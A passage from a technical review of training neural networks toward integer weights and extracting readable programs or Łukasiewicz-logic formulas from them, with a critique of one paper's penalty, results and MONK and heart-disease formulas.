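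As the sum grows, the grid step gets closer to plain rounding. In the limit, the method becomes straight-through estimation. That technique is not well understood, but this limit lets us interpret it as the end point of training with a penalty.

For a convex task loss, Jin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final weights are from optimal. With suitable step sizes, the expected excess in the combined loss after t steps is at most

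GR(2 + 1.5 ln t)/√t

where G limits how steep the combined loss can be and R is now the distance from the starting point to the nearest minimum. The bound is about 0.16 · GR after 10,000 steps and 0.023 · GR after a million. Earlier proofs covered only the average of all the weights visited during training. That average is useless here, since a weight that alternates between 1 and 2 averages 1.5. The task loss of a neural network is not convex, however, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the networks in their experiments.

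A theorem that does reach some neural networks comes from Ma and Xiao (2025), in *Quantization through Piecewise-Affine Regularization*. With n training examples and d weights, at least a fraction

1 − n/d

of the weights lie exactly on the grid wherever the combined loss has a stationary point. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 weights, that means at least 9,000 weights. The reason is that a weight can rest between grid values only if the task's slope for it equals one of a few fixed numbers. The task's slopes for all the weights are a mixture of n patterns, one for each example, so except by coincidence no more than n weights can meet that condition.

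The theorem covers convex and non-convex penalties made of straight pieces, as long as no piece is flat. A hat penalty on a finite range qualifies if its peaks also count as grid points, although a weight is unlikely to settle on a peak. The sine penalty doesn't qualify because it has no corners. The model must also be smooth, which allows tanh networks but excludes ReLU networks, and it must meet a technical condition on its gradients. If the model has more training examples than weights, as is usual for large language models, the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the weights are at the right grid values.

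PARQ, the version Jin and colleagues tested, simplifies the theory considerably. The user never sets λ or the slopes. The program recomputes the grid from the hidden weights at every training step, and a schedule gradually shifts the grid step from leaving the weights unchanged to rounding them fully. A two-value grid consists of plus and minus the average absolute value of the hidden weights. The values in a four-value grid need not be evenly spaced, so they are generally not integers times a scale.

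Jin and colleagues compared PARQ with straight-through estimation and with BinaryRelax, an older method based on the squared distance to the grid. They averaged accuracy over three runs with two-valued weights. The networks tested included DeiT image transformers of different sizes.

| Network and dataset | Unrounded | Straight-through | BinaryRelax | PARQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.82% | 89.56% | 89.98% | 90.48% |
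| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.08% | 91.55% | 91.75% | 91.34% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.60% | 66.17% | 66.14% | 66.71% |
| DeiT-Ti, ImageNet | 71.91% | 51.62% | 52.62% | 52.51% |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 79.80% | 70.07% | 70.69% | 71.06% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.73% | 78.79% | 79.02% | 79.35% |

PARQ beat straight-through estimation on five of the six networks, by half a point to a point. Across the 30 combinations of network and grid size, PARQ had the highest average in 17, BinaryRelax in 12 and straight-through estimation in one. PARQ came last on DeiT-Ti with a three-value grid. BinaryRelax does not correspond to a convex penalty, so its strong results suggest that much of the benefit comes from introducing rounding gradually rather than from convexity.

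### Penalties that find their own scale

Taner and colleagues derive their regularisers, which need no chosen scale, from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers g and h,

(Σg²)(Σh²) − (Σgh)² ≥ 0

and the left side is zero only when one list is a multiple of the other. If g contains the squares of the weights and h contains only ones, that happens when all the squares are equal, which gives the two-valued penalty. For three values, g contains the cubes and h the weights themselves:

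Σw² · Σw⁶ − (Σw⁴)²

If the cube of every weight is the same fixed multiple of that weight, each weight must be 0, α or −α for some shared α. A third version similarly restricts the weights to 0 and α, which can be read as "absent" and "present".

Each formula is equivalent to an ordinary penalty with the scale always set to its best value. For the weights 0.6, 0 and −0.3, the implicit scale of the three-valued penalty is α = 0.55. If all the weights double, so does α.

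In their network experiments, Taner and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained it with the penalty but without rounding. They then rounded the weights and trained only the scales and the remaining unrounded parameters for a few more passes. Each output channel had its own scale, and the first and last layers stayed continuous. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-20 with two-valued weights was 0.9 points below the best methods they list. On ImageNet, the gap for ResNet-18 was 4.9 points with two values and 2.8 with three.

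These results are respectable for a penalty without straight-through estimation, given that Naumov and colleagues' networks collapsed at 4 and 2 bits. They suggest that penalty-only training can avoid that collapse. The automatic scale can't be given all the credit, because the experiments differ in other ways too. Naumov and colleagues rounded every layer and did not retrain anything afterwards.

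A practical drawback of the three-valued penalty is that it involves eighth powers of the weights, so it is tiny when the weights are around 0.05. Taner and colleagues set λ to 100,000 for three values and to 10 for two, although changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. They warn that such high powers can slow convergence near the minimum.

### Integers in a network's memory

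A network may compute with integers even when its weights look like arbitrary decimals, because training can store the integers in stretched or rotated coordinates. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) search for those coordinates after training. Their program, MIPS, turns a recurrent network into Python code in four steps by analysing its hidden state, the memory the network carries from one item in a list to the next.

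1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy.
2. It simplifies the network by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. It replaces the hidden states with integers or bits.
4. It looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce how those integers or bits change, and writes them out as a program.

The second step uses the freedom that makes raw weights hard to read. If the hidden state h changes by the rule

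new h = Wh + Vx + b

then for any invertible matrix A, the network can store Ah instead, with AWA⁻¹ in place of W, AV in place of V and Ab in place of b. Once the output layer undoes A, the results are the same. MIPS picks a matrix that leaves W as close to diagonal as possible. An integer penalty acts on each weight in whatever coordinates training happens to use, so it has no direct way to make this change.

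In the third step, MIPS looks for regular spacing. If a one-number hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. With more dimensions, the points form a slanted lattice, and MIPS finds the directions that generate it. When the hidden states represent bits, MIPS groups them into clusters and tries every way of labelling the clusters. Two bits allow 24 labellings and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 21 trillion.

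Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, after discarding tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of them. In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30 from a single example list in up to three attempts. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

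The solved tasks include binary addition, running parity, sums of the last few numbers and simple simulations of Newton's laws. For binary addition, MIPS produced a program that uses the method taught in schools, with one variable for the output digit and one for the carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a formal verification tool to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not establish.

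MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, on finding the largest or smallest number so far, and on most remainder tasks. Sometimes noise put a few wrong integers into the table of hidden states, so no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored a continuous quantity, so there were no integers to find.

Integer weights do not guarantee a readable program. In one task, a network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplifying step, MIPS produced a correct program in which every variable was an integer and every multiplier was −1, 0 or 1. The program was still unreadable, with lines such as "−b + c + 190" and an output of 483 minus one of the variables. With the simplifying step, MIPS produced a readable program, also with small integer multipliers, that stored the last five numbers and added them.

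### Discrete choices in a transformer

*Weights to Code* builds discreteness into the architecture of its Discrete Transformer instead of looking for it afterwards. The model keeps each intermediate result as a separate number and appends new results to a list. Later components can therefore refer to earlier results without the interference that comes from mixing them in shared vectors, as an ordinary transformer does.

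Each component has to select its inputs from that list. Early in training, the selection is a weighted mixture of several candidates, and a setting called the temperature controls how mixed it is. Without the random noise that sampling adds, the usual formula gives two candidates with scores of 1 and 0 shares of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first gets 99.995%. Lowering the temperature during training therefore serves the same purpose as raising λ for a penalty, but it makes the connections discrete rather than the weights.

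The architecture also separates moving data from calculating with it. An attention component only copies a number from another position in the sequence. A small network, usually with two inputs, performs a single calculation. After training, the extraction program goes through the components:

- For attention, it tests whether the component always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
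- For each small network, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them, such as 2u₁ + u₂.
- Starting from the output, it works backwards and replaces each intermediate number with its formula, ignoring those with negligible weight in the output.

The tasks cover arithmetic, tracking variables and combinations of nonlinear operations. In one example, the procedure recovered a formula for whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. *Weights to Code* reports success comparable to MIPS's on the discrete tasks they share. The Discrete Transformer can also handle tasks with continuous intermediate values, which MIPS's integer tables exclude.

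The networks solved their tasks before all their choices had become discrete. Madsen and Johansen aimed for the same order by delaying their penalty. The weights inside the small calculating networks stay continuous, but nobody has to read them, because each network has so few inputs that a search can find its formula from its behaviour alone.

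## Integer weights read as logical formulas

In a Łukasiewicz network, a person can read the formula from the weights, whereas with the Discrete Transformer a program has to search for the formula that each small network computes. This is possible because a Łukasiewicz neuron with suitable integer weights computes a logical "and" or "or" exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways of training Łukasiewicz networks, one of which uses an integer penalty.

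### Neurons as "and" and "or"

In ordinary logic a statement is either false (0) or true (1). Łukasiewicz logic also allows every value in between, so a statement can be 0.7 true. Its basic operations are

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

When x and y are each 0 or 1, "x and y" and "x or y" have their usual meanings. Values between 0 and 1 can give surprising results. If x is 0.7 and y is 0.6, "x and y" is 0.3 and "x or y" is 1. If both are 0.5, "x and y" is 0.

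Each neuron in these networks adds its weighted inputs and a bias b, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. With two inputs and both weights equal to 1, the sum is x + y + b. The neuron computes "and" when b = −1 and "or" when b = 0. Its output is always 0 for integer biases below −1 and always 1 for integer biases above 0.

A weight of −1 negates its input. For example, weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of 0 give max(0, x − y), which is "x and not y". A neuron with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 is an "and" if its bias is 1 − p and an "or" if its bias is n. Substituting each neuron's formula into the next layer gives a formula for the whole network.

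Some neurons fit neither pattern. One example has inputs x, y and z with weights −1, 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. For true-or-false inputs, it outputs 1 when at least two of "not x", y and z are true. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) calls such a neuron "un-representable" and replaces it with a similar formula, for example "z or (y and not x)", which matches the neuron's output in seven of the eight possible cases.

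An exact formula does exist. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that works for any neuron of this kind with integer weights. It reduces one weight by 1 at a time until only simple pieces remain. Here the result is

(y or (z and not x)) and (z or not x)

The drawback is that the formula can be long. If the absolute values of the weights add up to m, inputs can appear in it up to 2^m − 1 times in total. This limit is 7 for this neuron, but over a million for a neuron with 20 weights of 1 or −1. In a plain "and" of 20 inputs, each input appears once.

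Networks with non-integer weights can also be written as exact formulas. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) reviews older theorems that match networks with fractional or real weights to extended versions of the logic. In the version for real weights, the formula can multiply a statement by any real number, so a weight of 0.3718 would appear as "0.3718 times x", which is no easier to read than the weight itself. With integer weights, the formula can be written with only "and", "or" and "not".

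The same function can also have many formulas. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* that, apart from degenerate cases, two integer-weight ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when one network's formula can be transformed into the other's using the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic. Two training runs can therefore produce formulas that look unrelated but are equivalent, much as Gan and Xie's runs produced different coefficients for the same physical law.

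### Three training methods

Leandro's second-order method, Levenberg–Marquardt, has no integer penalty. It changes the weights by

Δw = −(JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹Jᵀe

where e lists the errors on the training examples, J contains the slope of each error with respect to each weight, I is the identity matrix, and μ limits the step. The 2016 paper used μ times the diagonal of JᵀJ instead of μI, which allows huge steps when the slopes are small. For one weight with a slope of 0.01, an error of 1 and μ = 0.01, the old rule moves the weight by 99 and the new one by 0.99.

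These networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output in a "merge neuron" whose two weights are fixed at 1. Leandro proves that a merge neuron computes an exact "and" if its bias is −1 and an exact "or" if its bias is 0, whatever the weights inside the layer. The proof assumes that the layer's output lies between 0 and 1, but the paper defines the layer as a plain weighted sum, which can fall outside that range. If the layer's input is 0 and its output is 2, a merge neuron with a bias of −1 outputs 1, although "and" should give 0 when one input is false. Even when the assumption holds, knowing that a merge neuron combines the layer's input and output with "and" is of little use if the formula for the layer's output is unreadable.

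The next method, straight-through estimation with Adam, treats a hidden weight as 1 or −1 if its absolute value is above 1/3, and as 0 otherwise.

The penalty method also uses Adam, and minimises

task loss + λ_s Σ|w| + λ_a Σw²(1 − w²)

The λ_s term encourages sparsity by pushing every weight toward zero. The λ_a term is meant to attract weights to −1, 0 and 1, and it is not periodic because it does not repeat beyond those values. Leandro calls the method "proximal regularization", but it adds its penalties to the loss and lacks ProxQuant's separate step that moves weights toward the grid.

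Both penalties stay off for the first 65% of the training budget so the network can fit the data. They rise gradually during the remaining 35% and become ten times stronger near the end. Leandro explains that with a 50/50 split, the sparsity term shrinks the weights to zero before the network has fitted the data, while an 80/20 split leaves too little time for the weights to reach integers reliably. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these alternatives.

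In the last 15% of training, all three methods also pass the weights through a cosine function. For a weight between 0 and 1 it is

Υₙ(w) = cosⁿ((1 − w)π/2)

and negative weights are treated symmetrically. With n = 2, the function moves 0.7 to 0.79 and 0.3 to 0.21, so both get closer to the nearest integer. The schedule then raises n to 4, 8 and 16 to sharpen the effect. Leandro writes that the function approaches rounding as n grows, but it actually approaches rounding toward zero, because any number below 1 shrinks toward 0 when raised to a high enough power.

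Applying the four versions of the function in turn can change the integer a weight ends at. A weight of 0.7 goes to 0.79, 0.81, 0.69 and finally 0.14, which rounds to 0, while a weight of 0.8 ends at 0.99. If training does not move the weights between versions, every positive weight below about 0.72 becomes 0, so the function removes connections with weights between 0.5 and about 0.72 that ordinary rounding would keep.

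### Results on six datasets

Leandro ran each method ten times on six public datasets. Three of them are the MONK problems, in which a program has to learn a rule about imaginary robots from attributes such as body shape and jacket colour. These are the average test accuracies:

| Dataset | Second-order | Second-order trials that reached integers | Straight-through | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
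| Mushroom | 66.8% | 6 of 10 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 9 of 10 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 of 10 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 of 10 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 of 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% (before rounding) | 0 of 10 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

Straight-through estimation and the penalty method reached integer weights in every trial. This is a weak measure of success, since a network whose weights are all zero also meets it. The printed algorithm rounds the weights before measuring their distance from the integers, so every trial of every method would pass. The second-order failures suggest that the actual program measured the distance before rounding.

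On every dataset except MONK-1, the penalty method gave the same answer for every input in all ten trials. The other methods were often little better. On heart disease, straight-through estimation beat a constant answer by only 0.7 points, and the second-order method did worse than a constant answer.

Leandro's best averages on the three MONK problems were 60.0%, 70.4% and 71.4%. The difficulty of the tasks does not explain these low scores. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) reports that an ordinary network with weight decay scored 100%, 100% and 97.2%.

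The mushroom result is also far below Leandro's earlier one, a short formula with a reported accuracy of 98.9%. Leandro first narrowed 111 yes-or-no features to a handful, and discarded unsuccessful networks and tried again. Leandro also measured accuracy on the data used to find the formula, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, choosing the inputs and restarting training may matter more than which of the three training methods is used.

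Results were also mixed in noise-free tests, where an exact integer solution existed. For the formula "(x₄ implies x₆) and (x₆ implies x₂)", where "x implies y" means "not x or y", the second-order method recovered the exact function in five of ten trials. The penalty method always output zero. For "x₁ and (x₃ implies x₆)", the second-order method succeeded in only one of ten trials.

### An exact formula for an incomplete rule

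The best result came from the second-order method's first trial on MONK-3. It reached integers in six steps, with 97.2% accuracy, and gave the formula

not (body_shape or jacket_colour)

Each input stands for one value of an attribute, and the accuracy is consistent with these two inputs standing for "octagonal body" and "blue jacket". Under that reading, a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue.

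Leandro writes that this formula captures the true rule and attributes the remaining 2.8% of errors to noise in the data. However, Thrun and colleagues put noise only in the training examples, and their rule has a second part: a robot also belongs if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. The formula therefore misclassifies the 12 octagonal robots with green jackets and swords among the 432 test robots, which accounts for the whole 2.8%. Several rule-learning programs in the 1991 comparison scored 100%.

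The formula describes what the network does on this dataset, but the network learned an incomplete rule. A reader cannot tell this from the weights without the true rule or test data.

The reading is exact only for true-or-false inputs. The merge neuron computes "y and y", where y is "body_shape or jacket_colour", and Leandro simplifies this to y. The two are equal when y is 0 or 1, but when y is 0.5, "y and y" is 0 rather than 0.5. The MONK inputs are all 0 or 1, so the difference does not matter for them.

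### The heart-disease formula

The heart-disease formula comes from one selected trial of the penalty method and uses 5 of the 22 input features:

disease = not (not t and not s and not v) and not (h and not v and not c)

Here t is resting blood pressure, s is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, v is the number of narrowed blood vessels, h is the highest heart rate reached, and c is 1 for patients whose chest pain is classed as asymptomatic. The other four inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Written as arithmetic, the formula is

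A = max(0, 1 − t − s − v)

B = max(0, h − v − c)

disease = max(0, 1 − A − B)

The formula classifies a patient as having heart disease if the result is above 0.5. One healthy patient in the paper has t = 0.27, h = 0.79 and zeros for the rest. A is then 0.73, B is 0.79, and the disease score is 0.

Anyone can check this calculation, but the logical wording can mislead. Leandro explains that the formula predicts disease when neither group of healthy signs is satisfied. If A and B are both 0.3, neither group is even half true, yet the disease score is only 0.4 and the formula classifies the patient as healthy. This happens because weak signs of health add up, which is clearer from the arithmetic than from the wording.

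The meaning of a weight of 1 also depends on the scaling. Tezcan, Kursun and Dursun (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Heart Disease Prediction*, list blood pressures from 94 to 200 and vessel counts from 0 to 3 for the same data. With these ranges, a rise of 106 in blood pressure counts as much toward A as three vessels. This equivalence comes from the extremes in the data, not from a medical finding. To interpret the formula, a reader also has to know what v counts, and the sources disagree. Tezcan, Kursun and Dursun describe it as the number of vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique, while Leandro describes it as the number that are more than half blocked.

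Leandro reports 85.0% accuracy on 61 test patients, with 21 of the 24 disease cases identified. The percentages fit 60 patients better, since 51 out of 60 is 85.0%, and the reported 83.3% for healthy patients matches 30 out of 36 but no whole number out of 37. On 60 test patients from the same source, Tezcan and colleagues report 85.0% for a random forest and 83.3% for logistic regression. The formula is competitive with these, though choosing one trial after seeing its result tends to make a method look better than it is.

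This trial's 85.0% also conflicts with the table of results, which gives the penalty method 60.0% on heart disease with no variation across ten trials. Either the formula came from another run or the table is wrong. Leandro adds that v appeared in all ten penalty trials, which is hard to reconcile with ten constant answers.

The paper describes the MONK-3 formula as the only one that could be extracted without approximation. But the printed heart-disease formula should also qualify, because its three active neurons all match the pattern for "and" exactly.

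### The penalty has no minimum at 1 or −1

The penalty that is supposed to attract weights to −1, 0 and 1 has a mathematical flaw. Leandro notes correctly that w²(1 − w²) is zero at all three values and describes a "potential well" around each. A zero is not necessarily a minimum, however. The slope is

2w − 4w³

which is 0 at w = 0 but −2 at w = 1. The penalty therefore pushes a weight of 1 upward. At w = 2 the penalty is −12, and it keeps falling without limit. The same happens in the other direction beyond −1.

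For example, with a flat task loss, λ_a = 1, no sparsity term and a step size of 0.05, a weight that starts at 0.8 passes 1 on the fifth step of plain gradient descent and 4 on the tenth. Adam would limit the size of the steps but not change their direction. The task loss can't keep the weights from growing for long either, because the network's output stays between 0 and 1, so the squared error never exceeds 1.

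At the end of training, the program clips all weights to the range from −1 to 1, so a weight of 4 becomes 1. The flaw is therefore not visible in the final weights, but the network was trained with a weight of 4, and clipping it to 1 can change the output considerably.

Squaring the bracket fixes the problem. The penalty w²(1 − w²)² has the slope

2w(1 − w²)(1 − 3w²)

and true minima at −1, 0 and 1. The two slopes compare as follows:

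| Weight | Slope of w²(1 − w²) | Slope of w²(1 − w²)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.45 | −0.53 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −4.51 | 3.51 |

The corrected penalty pushes a weight of 1.2 back toward 1, while the original pushes it further away. The corrected penalty also sends fewer weights to zero, because its push changes direction at 0.58, compared with 0.71 for the original.

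The original formula, (1 − w²)w², can work if the weights cannot go past 1. Deng and Zhang (2020), in *Sparsity-Control Ternary Weight Networks*, use the more general penalty (α − w²)w². They write each weight as w = tanh(θ), which always lies between −1 and 1, so a weight that the penalty pushes outward approaches 1 or −1 and stays there. They report matching the accuracy of unrounded networks on several benchmarks. A larger α sends more weights to zero, because the penalty pushes a weight toward zero when its absolute value is below √(α/2) and outward when it is above.

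Leandro could also clamp the weights after every step, as Madsen and Johansen do, instead of clipping them only at the end. Another option is the hat-shaped penalty in *Adaptive Binary-Ternary Quantization* (2019). With its scale set to 1, it is

| | |w| − ½ | − ½ |

which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and rises beyond them.

### What could have caused the constant answers

Leandro argues that the sparsity term causes the constant answers by removing useful weights before the three-value penalty can stabilise them. This is plausible, but the three-value penalty also pushes every weight between −0.71 and 0.71 toward zero. With λ_s = λ_a, the two terms together push every weight below about 0.88 in magnitude toward zero, unless the task loss outweighs them. Weights that grow far beyond 1 could also produce constant answers by keeping neurons stuck at 0 or 1, where their slopes vanish.

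Some results suggest causes other than the sparsity term. On breast cancer, the second-order method, which has no sparsity term, scored 63.2% in all ten trials, the same as the penalty method's constant answer. Leandro attributes the penalty method's short training times on the mushroom and breast-cancer data to early stopping in the first phase, when both penalties are still off. If training ended there, neither penalty can have caused the collapse. The weights start small, and any that stayed small would round to zero.

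Leandro suggests that the failure is related to the density of the features. But all three MONK problems use the same 17 features, and only MONK-1 avoided the collapse. The collapse also persisted across a wide range of λ_s and λ_a. If that range included very small values of λ_s, this is evidence that the sparsity term is not the sole cause.

A better test would train each network through the first phase, save a copy, and continue from that copy in six runs, three with the sparsity term and three without it. In each group, one run would have no three-value penalty, one would use w²(1 − w²), and one would use w²(1 − w²)². Everything else would stay the same, including the random seeds. The experimenter would measure accuracy at the end of the first phase, before the cosine function, after it, and after the final rounding.

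If the sparsity term is responsible, the constant answers should disappear in the runs without it. If they disappear only with the corrected penalty, the flaw at 1 and −1 is the more likely cause. If even the run with neither penalty gives a constant answer, the measurements would show whether the network failed to learn in the first phase or whether the cosine function or the rounding erased what it had learned.
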